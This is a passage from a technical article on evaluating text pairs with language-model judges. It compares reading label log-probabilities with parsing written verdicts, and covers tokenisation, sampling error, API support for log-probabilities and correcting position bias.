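| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling raised Gemma-2-9B's average accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 25.9 points, the largest gain of any model tested, but made almost no difference to Qwen-2-7B, which usually opened with a label anyway. Instructing the model to answer only with one of the options was less reliable, and lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy on MMLU from 65.1% to 58.1%. Even with prefilling, Phi-4-14B's most probable token was a label on fewer than half of the questions, so a researcher still has to check the total probability on the labels.

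Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.1% accuracy without prefilling, compared with about 25% for guessing, although it would have opened with a label on fewer than one question in ten. The labels' probabilities can therefore be quite informative even when they are small, but a researcher can't count on this. When the small Qwen3 judges of Villuri and colleagues would have opened with something other than a label, the labels' probabilities mostly reflected the order of the candidates.

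Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable label with the answer that chat models then wrote. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In many of the mismatches, the model had refused to answer. On MMLU, the smaller model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities.

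One of their prompts included a dummy question with the answer "C" to show the format. With that prompt, the larger Llama 2 model's most probable label was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt included an instruction to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. An example ending in "Preferred Summary=1" could bias a pairwise judge in the same way.

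These chat models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones can favour a particular opening just as strongly. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured how Gemma4-31B begins its answers to mathematics word problems. The instruction-tuned version gave its favourite opening token an average probability of 0.995, while the twentieth most probable token got about 0.0000003. When the researchers forced the model to begin with one of the less probable tokens, its answers were correct almost as often. For such a model, the probability of an opening token mostly reflects how the model usually phrases its answers. If its usual opening isn't a label, the two labels and all other tokens share about half a percent of the probability.

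The problem comes mainly from where in the response the researcher reads the probabilities. In *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers changed less than first-token choices when the prompt varied, except for a Mistral model whose first token matched its written answer. For that model, both methods were about equally robust.

### Spaces, capitals and longer labels

Even when a judge is about to give its verdict, several tokens may stand for the same label. Many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "A" with a space in front as a different token from "A" alone. Researchers end some prompts with "Answer:", where the natural next token is the letter with a space in front, and others with a space after the colon, where it is the letter alone.

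*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the difference on 15 open-weight models. On MMLU, every model scored higher when the researchers left the space out of the prompt and read the joined token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. Most gains were small. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The largest gain the study reports was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU:

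| Model | Bare letter | Letter joined to space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

The gain for Llama 3.1 8B remained when the prompt contained five solved examples. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, so the effect on a pairwise judge could be larger or smaller. The effect would matter most on close pairs, where a small shift in the difference between the two log-probabilities can change the winner.

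With digits, the choice made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokeniser always splits a space from the digit after it. But if the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model would write a space before the digit, the next token is the space and the digit comes one position later, so the researcher has to put the space in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' ending, "Preferred Summary=", avoids this problem because nobody would expect a space after the equals sign.

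Another remedy is to add up the variants of each label. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* does this for "red" and "Red", each with and without a space in front. Suppose a judge divides its probability like this:

| Token | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Letter joined to space | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The bare letters alone give [0.60, 0.40], while the totals give [0.75, 0.25]. The totals have to be sums of probabilities, because adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities. Lower-case letters need more care, because "a" is much more likely to be the English article than a verdict.

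A label can also consist of several tokens. Liusie and colleagues used "Summary A" and "Summary B", and the probability of such a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P("Summary A") = P("Summary") × P("A" after "Summary")

If the two labels share their first token, as "Summary A" and "Summary B" do, the factor P("Summary") appears in both probabilities and cancels when the researcher rescales them. The result is the same as if the prompt had ended with "Summary" and the researcher had read only the letter's probability. The same is true of "(A)" and "(B)" when the opening bracket is a separate token.

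Labels that differ in a single token are safer than labels with no shared beginning. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the labels are "first" and "the second one", the longer one can be less probable for reasons unrelated to the quality of the output.

Badshah and colleagues also tell the judge to give its verdict as "A" or "B" in brackets, but they describe reading the letters' probabilities at the first token of the reply. A judge that followed the format exactly would start with a bracket, and both letters could have very low probabilities at that position. The extracted preferences were still right on 73% to 88% of pairs, so they were informative. Prefilling the brackets would remove the doubt about whether the probabilities were read at the right position.

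### Finding the verdict and missing labels

When a judge writes freely, the researcher first has to find the token that carries the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi have a rule for this:

1. If the judge followed the requested format, read the token at the place the format specifies.
2. Otherwise, take the latest position at which the possible verdict tokens have a total probability of more than 0.5.
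3. If there is no such position, record a tie.

Choosing the latest position makes sense because a judge's output often mentions both candidates before the verdict. The 0.5 threshold also acts as a check on the labels' total probability, which is 0.898 in the worked example above and passes. The total in the first flea example is exactly 0.50, which fails because it must exceed the threshold.

Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most probable tokens. If only one of the two labels is listed, the researcher can still set limits on the preference, because the missing label can't be more probable than the last token listed. If "1" has a probability of 0.970 and the last listed token has 0.002, then "1" has at least 0.970/0.972, or 99.8%, of the two labels' combined probability. If "1" has only 0.03 and the last token has 0.01, its share could be anything from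 75% to almost 100%. If neither label is listed, the judge was about to write something else, and the researcher should change the prompt or prefill the reply.

Missing labels are more common with models whose probabilities are very concentrated. Giving a missing label a probability of zero turns the preference into a one-hot label, which removes the information the researcher was trying to get. Leaving out every pair with a missing label is also a poor solution, because these are often the pairs on which the judge's preference was strongest.

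### What the probabilities offer

The main practical argument is that reading the probabilities takes less computation than sampling answers. The judge processes the prompt once and computes one set of next-token probabilities, which give its preference directly. Estimating the same preference from sampled text takes many answers. If the true preference is 0.777, the standard error is about 0.09 with 20 samples and about 0.04 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than 1,700 samples.

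Reading the probabilities also avoids the need for a program to interpret the judge's prose, which can be hard. When Wang, Ma and colleagues tried to extract chat models' answers to the survey questions by matching strings, they got the right option only 55% of the time. They reached 99% by fine-tuning a separate model on about 1,000 hand-labelled replies. Cappelletti and colleagues found that reading a prefilled answer token often gave accuracy comparable to letting the model write freely and having another model extract its choice, with less computation.

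The result is also repeatable, since it involves no random sampling. Greedy decoding shares this advantage over sampled verdicts. Both methods are repeatable only if the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues warn that exact reproduction of their labels isn't guaranteed, because the PaLM 2 models that Google offers to the public can change.

Finally, a preference distribution contains more information than a one-hot label, and Badshah and colleagues provide evidence that the additional information is useful. They compared the probability a judge gave to its choice with a confidence score the judge wrote when asked. Across four judges and three benchmarks, the probabilities separated right choices from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.80. The written scores were usually closer to the judge's overall accuracy, but they separated right choices from wrong ones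 no better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50.

### One question in one order

For a single comparison in one order, reading the probabilities gives the same winner as greedy decoding, as long as the judge's most probable token is one of the two labels. Rescaling doesn't change the winner because it divides both probabilities by the same number. In the worked example, "1" leads by 0.698 to 0.200 before rescaling and by 0.777 to 0.223 after it, and greedy decoding would also pick "1".

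In Badshah and colleagues' results, for example, the probability and the written confidence score had exactly the same accuracy for each judge and benchmark, because both described the same greedy choice. Lee and colleagues measured agreement, which also counts only the winner, so their 78% agreement on summaries doesn't show that the size of the preference means anything.

A researcher who only wants the winner of one comparison in one order gains speed and easier parsing from the probabilities, but not accuracy. The size of the preference becomes useful when the researcher does something else with it:

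- average it with other readings, such as one with the candidates in the opposite order, so that a strong preference can outweigh a weak one;
- compare it with a threshold, to decide which verdicts to accept;
- combine it with many other comparisons, to rank a set of candidates;
- train another model on it as a soft label.

### Accepting only the clearer verdicts

Badshah and colleagues use a threshold to limit the share of wrong verdicts. They average the judge's probabilities over both orders and calculate the entropy of the result, which measures how undecided the judge is. For an averaged preference p, it is

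s = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.693, and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. For p = 0.777 it is 0.531. Their system accepts a verdict if the entropy is below a threshold. Otherwise it gives no verdict, so that a person or a stronger judge could decide.

They set the threshold using pairs that humans have already labelled. If at most 10% of accepted verdicts may be wrong, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 points and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The system uses the highest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1 point. With 100 accepted verdicts, 9 errors give 9.1 − 8.1 = 1 and pass, while 10 errors give 0 and fail. Requiring 1 point instead of 0 leaves a safety margin for the next, unlabelled pair.

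With this 10% limit, the judge Qwen2.5-7B accepted 24.6% of MT-Bench pairs and was wrong on 9.7% of them. Without a threshold, it was wrong on 26.9% of all pairs. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 54.3% and stayed within the limit. A simpler rule, which treated the judge's confidence as a true probability and accepted verdicts above 90%, had error rates of 18% to 25% on the same benchmark. The probabilities ranked the verdicts usefully but were too high, so the method needs human labels. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones, so its guarantee would not hold on a different kind of text.

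### Ranking many candidates

Liusie and colleagues ranked candidates by comparing each one with all the others. One of their test sets has 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 articles. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 16 × 15 = 240 judgments per article, and each summary's score is the share of its comparisons it won. For most models with at least 3 billion parameters, the rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.5. When the same models rated each summary from 1 to 10 instead, the correlation never exceeded 0.2.

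That method uses only the winners. The probabilities make it possible to rank candidates with fewer comparisons, because they also indicate how far apart two candidates are. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, build on a "soft" version of the Bradley-Terry model. In either version, the predicted probability that candidate i beats candidate j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where s is a candidate's strength and σ is the logistic function. If the judge prefers candidate i to candidate j with probability p, the comparison contributes this factor to the likelihood:

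σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)^p × (1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ))^(1−p)

For a single comparison, the factor is largest when σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) equals p. The best estimate of the difference in strength is then the difference between the two log-probabilities, which was 1.25 in the flea example. With a one-hot label, p is 1 and the factor keeps growing as the difference in strength gets larger, so one win shows which candidate is stronger but not by how much.

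Suppose a judge prefers summary A to summary B with probability 0.777 and A to summary C with probability 0.60. If the researcher keeps only the winners, A is first and the order of B and C is unknown. With the probabilities, the researcher can place B 1.25 below A in log-odds and C 0.41 below A. C therefore ranks above B, although the judge never compared them, and the predicted probability that the judge would prefer C to B is about 0.70.

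This prediction is only as good as the judge's consistency, which Qian and colleagues found to be limited. More comparisons help, because the fitted strengths are then a compromise between many readings, and Fathullah and Gales look for the comparisons that help most. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Estimate each candidate's strength and the uncertainty of the estimates.
2. Find the pair whose current order is most likely to be wrong.
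3. Have the judge compare that pair.
4. Add the resulting probability and estimate the strengths again.

The second step depends on both the estimated gap between two candidates and the uncertainty in that gap. If the gap is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that the order is wrong is about 34%. If the gap is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is about 2%. A rule that always chose the most uncertain gap would pick the second pair, although comparing that pair would almost certainly leave the ranking unchanged. Fathullah and Gales found that choosing pairs by their chance of being in the wrong order cut the number of comparisons needed by about half. The exact formula for the strengths had little effect on the final ranking.

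The savings matter most for large sets. One of their datasets has 1,056 stories, which means 557,040 comparisons even if the judge compares each pair in only one order. Sorting the candidates is another way to avoid comparing every pair. Fathullah and Gales describe an earlier method, Pairwise-Preference Search, as a variation of merge sort that uses the judge's probabilities. Merge sort repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones by comparing the candidates at the front of each list. The standard version needs at most 49 comparisons to sort 16 summaries, which form 120 pairs. It uses only the winner of each comparison and assumes that the results are consistent, so a wrong verdict between two close candidates can put others in the wrong place. The probabilities show which of the judge's decisions were close enough to check.

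## The case for taking the verdict the judge writes

Taking the choice from the text that the judge writes, which researchers call free-form decoding, works with any model that accepts a prompt.

### How a program finds the verdict

The prompt usually asks for a mark that is unlikely to appear by accident, such as the bracketed letters of the MT-Bench prompt. The program searches the output for the possible marks and records a verdict if it finds exactly one of them. This can fail in four ways:

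- The output contains no verdict, for example because it reached its length limit halfway through the explanation.
- It contains two verdicts, for example because the judge repeats the instructions, marks included, before it decides.
- The judge refuses to compare the candidates, which is most likely when they deal with something harmful.
- The judge makes a clear choice but doesn't use the mark.

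When the program finds two marks, the last one is the better guess, because the prompt asks for the verdict at the end. When it finds none, the researcher can run the judge again with sampling or a different prompt, since greedy decoding would produce the same output. Recording a tie keeps the pair in the data but pulls the judge's score towards 50%. If the judge mostly refuses on one kind of question, dropping the pairs without a verdict would leave too few of that kind.

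In 2023, the failure rate depended heavily on the judge. Zheng and colleagues counted unusable outputs on their 80 pairs of similar answers under the default prompt, one that renamed the assistants, and one that asked for two scores instead of a choice.

| Judge | Default | Renamed | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 1.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
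| Vicuna-13B | 22.5% | 31.2% | 78.8% |

The three commercial models failed on at most three pairs. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often wrote clear verdicts that the program could not read, such as "Answer A is better than answer B".

A simple format helps weak models give usable answers. In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) had open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters choose which of two passages better answered a search query. The only expected outputs were "Passage A" and "Passage B", and about 0.02% of outputs broke the format. When the researchers asked the largest model to rank a whole list of passages, few of its outputs were usable, and some named only one passage.

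Developers can now also force the output into a fixed structure. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists a feature called Structured Outputs, which lets the developer supply a template of fields and allowed values. A judge's template could have one field for the explanation and another for the winner, with "1", "2" and "tie" as the only allowed values. The explanation should come first, because a model that fills in the winner first can only justify a choice it has already made. The template removes most parsing problems, but it can also hide that a pair was hard to judge, since a judge that would have written a hedged answer still has to enter one of the allowed values.

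An older method has the model call a function and pass the verdict as an argument. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the model does not always produce valid arguments and may invent some, so the developer's program still has to check them.

### Reasons that a person can check

A written verdict can include reasons. One MT-Bench user asked for four headlines about renewable bio-energy that were catchy, accurate and careful about the ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 preferred the first assistant and wrote that none of the second assistant's headlines dealt with ethics. Anyone can confirm this by reading the headlines, which wouldn't be possible if GPT-4 had given only a probability of 0.78.

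Zheng and colleagues tested whether people accept such reasons by showing human raters GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own vote. The raters called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. That leaves 41% in which they found the judgment reasonable but kept their own choice, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about taste. In some of the 34%, the confident, fluent writing may have persuaded raters more than the reasons did. Measuring this would have required showing other raters an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict, and the researchers report no such test.

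Explanations can also expose a judge's mistakes. In another case, two chatbots had to add up spending of $100 on science fiction books, $90 on history books and $90 on philosophy books. One answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 gave when it solved the problem without seeing the chatbots' answers. A reader can quickly spot the error in the written sum, but a bare "B" would have looked like a sound verdict because $295 is closer to the correct total than $115.

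However, an explanation may not give the real cause of a verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order, and it preferred whichever came first. It praised one answer for covering dress code and language when that answer came first, and the other for covering forms of address and eye contact when the order was reversed. Each answer did cover the topics it was praised for, so a person who checked only one of the explanations would have found nothing wrong.

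A judge that writes its verdict can also give answers other than a winner. Zheng and colleagues gave their judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always declared a tie. A researcher who compares only the probabilities of "1" and "2" would get a preference even on such a pair if the judge favoured one of the positions. A prompt can also let the judge say that it doesn't know enough to decide, and the researcher can see that refusal in the text but not in a preference distribution.

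### Which models return log-probabilities

Researchers can read a commercial model's log-probabilities only if the provider makes them available. Where OpenAI offers them, one setting returns the log-probability of each token in the reply. A second setting adds the most probable alternatives at each position, which pairwise judging requires because only one of the two labels appears in the reply. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a request to GPT-4.1 nano returned 20 alternatives per token. OpenAI later scheduled that small model for shutdown in October 2026.

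OpenAI's newer models mostly reason before they reply, which makes their token probabilities unavailable. In its GPT-6 guide, as of November 2026, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons. Developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, which the guide calls OpenAI's most intelligent model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They can also use older models. In October 2026, OpenAI still listed GPT-4o, whose probabilities Wang, Zhang and Choi used, with no shutdown date.

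Even with reasoning off, the log-probability settings have not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, forum users tested four models from the GPT-5 series. All four returned the log-probability of the generated token. GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives, but the other three produced a server error when the user asked for two or more. In a later test in the same thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives and GPT-5.4 mini returned an error. These errors look like faults rather than policy, because OpenAI has a separate error message for settings it doesn't support.

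Even without the alternatives' log-probabilities, the chosen token's log-probability sets a lower limit on the preference. If "1" has a probability of 0.698, "2" can have at most 0.302, so the preference for the first summary is at least 0.698. On close pairs, this limit can fall below 0.5.

A fixed output structure can also make the probabilities unavailable. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted to use log-probabilities as a sign of confidence in classification labels. The models returned them for ordinary text but returned an empty list when the user turned on Structured Outputs. At least on those models, the user could not read the probabilities while using the most reliable format for parsing.

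Google's support for log-probabilities has changed several times. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. That October, users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that log-probabilities had disappeared from the Gemini 2.5 models without an announcement. The preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro later stopped returning them from one day to the next, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* In 2026, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply on Google's forum said this was intended for all 3.x models. Some earlier access also had a daily limit, which one user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reached after three requests.

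Open-weight models avoid these restrictions because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Text Generation Inference, a program for running such models, returns the log-probability of every output token if the user asks for details, as *Add scores output from TGI* explains. It can also list the most probable alternatives, though normally not scores for the whole vocabulary. Another setting returns log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt. A researcher can then add "Summary A" to the end of the prompt, read its probability, and repeat this with "Summary B", which gives a probability for both labels even if one is not among the listed alternatives.

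| Model | Log-probabilities with reasoning off | Log-probabilities with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Reasoning can't be switched off | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, according to the guide | No |
| Gemini 3.x | No | No |
| Open-weight models run locally | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who need the strongest available judge therefore often have to use its written verdicts. Even when a provider offers probabilities, relying on them is risky because the provider can withdraw them. A system built on Gemini 2.5's log-probabilities would have stopped working overnight in October 2025, while one that parsed written verdicts would have kept running.

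### Estimating the preference by sampling

A researcher who can't get log-probabilities can sample the judge's verdict repeatedly and use the share of verdicts for each candidate, as Liusie and colleagues described. If the judge chooses the first flea summary in 15 of 20 answers, the estimated preference is [0.75, 0.25].

Each verdict works like the toss of a coin that lands on "1" with probability p. A single toss has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent tosses has a variance n times smaller. The standard error is the square root of that:

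standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a judge chooses the first summary with probability p = 0.777, the estimate from n = 20 sampled verdicts has a standard error of √(0.173/20), or about 0.09. The judge could easily choose the first summary 14 or 17 times, which would give an estimate of 0.70 or 0.85.

Fewer samples are enough if the researcher only wants to know the winner. If the judge prefers one summary with probability 0.777, it will choose the other in a single sampled verdict 22% of the time. With ten verdicts, the less favoured summary wins a majority only about 1% of the time, and the vote is tied about 4% of the time.

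Sampling is worst at measuring strong preferences. If a judge's true preference is 0.97, 20 sampled verdicts will all be the same more than half the time, and the estimate will then be [1, 0], the same as a one-hot label. After 20 identical verdicts, the true preference could still plausibly be as low as 0.86. A single reading of the log-probabilities would distinguish 0.86 from 0.97 and 0.97 from 0.999.

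The temperature also changes what the samples measure. At temperature T, the software divides the difference between the two log-probabilities by T before it picks a token. In the flea example, the difference is 1.25:

| Temperature | Share of verdicts for the first summary |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 |

Sampling reproduces the model's own preference only at a temperature of 1. A researcher who uses another temperature should report it, because two studies of the same judge could find different preferences for the same pair if their temperatures differ. Researchers can't always control the temperature with the GPT-6 models, since OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the setting when the model reasons. The share of verdicts each output gets then depends on whatever temperature OpenAI uses.

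These temperature figures apply when the judge writes its verdict first. If it writes an explanation first, each sample contains a different explanation, and the share of verdicts averages over them. Suppose 70% of a judge's explanations lead to a 0.99 probability of "1", and the other 30% lead to a probability of 0.01. Over many samples, the share of verdicts for "1" will be close to 0.70. A researcher who reads the log-probabilities after a single explanation will get 0.99 or 0.01 and miss the variation between explanations that repeated sampling can reveal.

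More samples reduce only the random error. If the judge favours the first position, 1,000 samples in one order will measure that bias precisely but not remove it.

The amount of computation depends on how much the judge writes. Suppose the flea prompt has 400 tokens and each answer has 150. Twenty separate runs process 20 × 550 = 11,000 tokens, more than 27 times as many as a single pass that only reads the probabilities. If the software stores its work on the prompt and reuses it, the total falls to 400 + 20 × 150 = 3,400 tokens, or 8.5 times as many. With the same reuse and single-digit answers, the total is about 420 tokens, hardly more than a single pass. Generated tokens also take longer than the same number of prompt tokens, because the model produces each answer one token at a time.

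In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) estimate that methods that combine several answers typically take 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single run. For judges that reason first, they used the share of repeated verdicts that agreed as a confidence score, and tried 5 to 30 samples at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Ten samples at a temperature of 0.7 worked best. If ten samples are enough, random error is probably not the main weakness of these scores, and drawing 30 would help little.

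### How often the two readings differ

Qin and colleagues compared written verdicts with probabilities. For each search query, their models judged every pair among 100 passages in both orders, making 9,900 judgments. In scoring mode, the researchers compared the probabilities of "Passage A" and "Passage B". In generation mode, they read the label the model wrote. In both modes, a passage got one point if it won in both orders and half a point if the results conflicted. The table shows how well the top ten passages matched human relevance ratings on two sets of queries, on a scale from 0 to 100.

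| Model | 2019 set, scoring | 2019 set, generation | 2020 set, scoring | 2020 set, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL (3B) | 69.75 | 69.59 | 68.12 | 67.75 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL (11B) | 69.87 | 69.94 | 69.85 | 69.53 |
| FLAN-UL2 (20B) | 72.42 | 72.37 | 70.68 | 70.69 |

The modes never differed by more than 0.4 points on this measure, as one would expect when the probabilities are used only to pick a winner and the model follows the format.

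The size of the preference matters when a researcher combines the results from the two orders. Wang and colleagues compared averaging the written verdicts from both orders with averaging the probabilities. The table gives accuracy for judges that answered without an explanation.

| Judge | RewardBench, written | RewardBench, probabilities | MT-Bench, written | MT-Bench, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
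| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 90.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 68.6% | 63.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8% | 59.1% | 51.5% | 65.5% |

Using averaged probabilities instead of the written verdict gained less than one point with GPT-4o but 10 to 14 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Conflicting written verdicts count as a tie, worth half a point, and small judges produce more of them, so they have more to gain from averaging. Across all the judges and formats Wang and colleagues tested, including those that score each text separately, averaging the probabilities beat the written answer in 92 of 120 cases.

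Neither comparison covers judges whose first token is not the verdict. Even with the outputs shown in a single order, such a judge's first-token probabilities can favor one output while its written verdict favors the other, as in the survey tests of Wang, Ma and colleagues. With greedy decoding, the mismatch disappears if the researcher reads the probabilities at the position where the judge writes its verdict.

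Prefilling the reply also removes the mismatch, but it does so by changing what the judge does. A model that would have explained itself, declared a tie or refused now has to give a label immediately. This is acceptable for comparing two texts with little compute, but less suitable for studying how a deployed judge behaves, because the deployed judge answers without the prefill and may decide differently.

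Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 3 models, because those models don't return probabilities. If they behave like GPT-4o, researchers may not lose much accuracy by using the written verdict, since strong judges give contradictory verdicts less often. The judges that gain most from probabilities are small open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read.

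## What to do when the verdict depends on the order

In the worked example, the judge gave the first flea summary a share of 0.777 when it came first in the prompt. Suppose the researcher swaps the two summaries and runs the judge again. The same summary is now labeled "2", and its share falls to 0.443. The judge's most probable answer is "1" both times, but "1" refers to a different summary in each run. The researcher must combine the two readings into one preference, and the available methods give different results.

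### How large the bias is

Lee and colleagues counted how often three sizes of PaLM 2 picked the same position before and after a swap.

| Judge | Same position in both orders | Usually favoured | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second | 62.7% |

On more than half of the pairs, the smallest model chose the same position in both orders. Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias may be one reason why smaller judges agree less with humans. The smallest model's score fits this explanation, since a judge that was right on 79% of the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders, and guessed on the other 56% of pairs, would score about 62.7%. Position bias explains at most 1.5 points of the 4.2-point gap between the two larger models, though, because the smaller of the two decided only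 three more pairs in a hundred by position.

The direction of the bias also changed with model size, so a correction that works for one model can be wrong for another from the same family.

Older judges did worse on Zheng and colleagues' 80 pairs of similar answers. The table compares the default prompt with one that renamed the assistants.

| Judge (2023) | Consistent, default names | Consistent, renamed | Favoured first, renamed | Favoured second, renamed |
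|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 38.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 56.2% | 11.2% | 28.7% |

Renaming more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency, and its remaining bias favored the second position. Renaming barely affected GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues suspect that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these models read text left to right, but they did not test either explanation.

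These figures are low partly because even people could not always tell the answers apart. How often a verdict flips depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so GPT-4's 65% and PaLM 2 L's 82% don't show which model was more biased.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models as judges on 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries from the SummEval collection. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table shows how many of the 1,000 verdicts changed with the order.

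| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

The "other changes" are presumably cases where one order gives a winner and the other gives a tie. Zhang and colleagues calculate their percentages from the order-sensitive pairs only, so their 83% figure for GPT-4o-mini's preference for the second position covers 27% of all pairs.

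Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second, in both orders, on almost four pairs in five, which is worse than PaLM 2 XS. The result could depend on the prompt, as Claude-v1's did, but the model also did badly in another study. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. On Chatbot Arena, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the order was swapped, along with Mistral-Small 3.2, GLM4-9B, Qwen3-30B with reasoning off and the tiny DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Size seems to be a useful guide to this bias within one family of models but a poor one across families, so a researcher has to measure the bias of each new judge.

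### Three remedies

The remedy that takes the least compute is to choose the order at random for each pair and run the judge once. For the flea summaries, this makes the verdict random, because whichever summary comes first will win. Zheng and colleagues call this the more aggressive approach and say it can work at a large scale, where each system comes first about half the time and neither benefits from the bias.

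They took a more conservative approach themselves, running the judge in both orders and recording a tie if the winner changed. Under this rule, the flea summaries would tie.

The third remedy also takes two runs but averages the probabilities. Lee and colleagues did this for all their labels. For the flea pair, the average is (0.777 + 0.443)/2 = 0.610, so the first summary wins by a modest margin.

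For comparing two systems, the first two remedies give the same result on average. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 questions. It picks the same position in both orders on 40 of them, and on the other 60 it chooses A 45 times and B 15 times. If those 40 count as ties, worth half a win each, A scores 45 + 20 = 65. If each question is instead run once in a random order, position decides those 40, and A wins about 20 of them, give or take 3. The expected score is again 65, with more noise but half as many runs. The researcher could use the saved runs to ask another 100 questions, which would often reduce the error more than repeating the first 100 in the other order.

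Both methods also pull A's win rate towards 50%, below the 75% it achieved on questions where the judge was consistent. Random order is unsuitable when individual verdicts matter, such as when a developer picks one of two drafts to publish.

### Why averaging works

In a simple model, the judge's log-odds in favour of the first flea summary would be d if position had no effect, and the judge adds b to the log-odds of whichever candidate comes first. The log-odds for the first flea summary are then d + b when it is shown first and d − b after the swap, so averaging the two recovers d.

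In the example, the log-odds are 1.25 in the original order and −0.23 after the swap, so:

- d = (1.25 − 0.23)/2 = 0.51
- b = (1.25 + 0.23)/2 = 0.74

The written verdicts disagree because the push towards the first position, b, is larger than the preference for the first summary, d. The log-odds d + b and d − b have opposite signs whenever b is larger than d in absolute value.

The averaged probability, where σ is the logistic function, is

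p̄ = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

For any b, this average is above 0.5 when d is positive and below 0.5 when d is negative. When d = 0, the two terms are σ(b) and σ(−b), which add up to 1, so the average is 0.5. Because σ is an increasing function, a positive d raises both terms and a negative d lowers both.

It does make a difference to how far the average is from one half. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the ends. A strong bias moves both readings to the flat parts, where a preference of a given size changes the probability less. Cai and colleagues derive the exact relation:

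p̄ − ½ = (σ(d) − ½) × (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²), where u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2)

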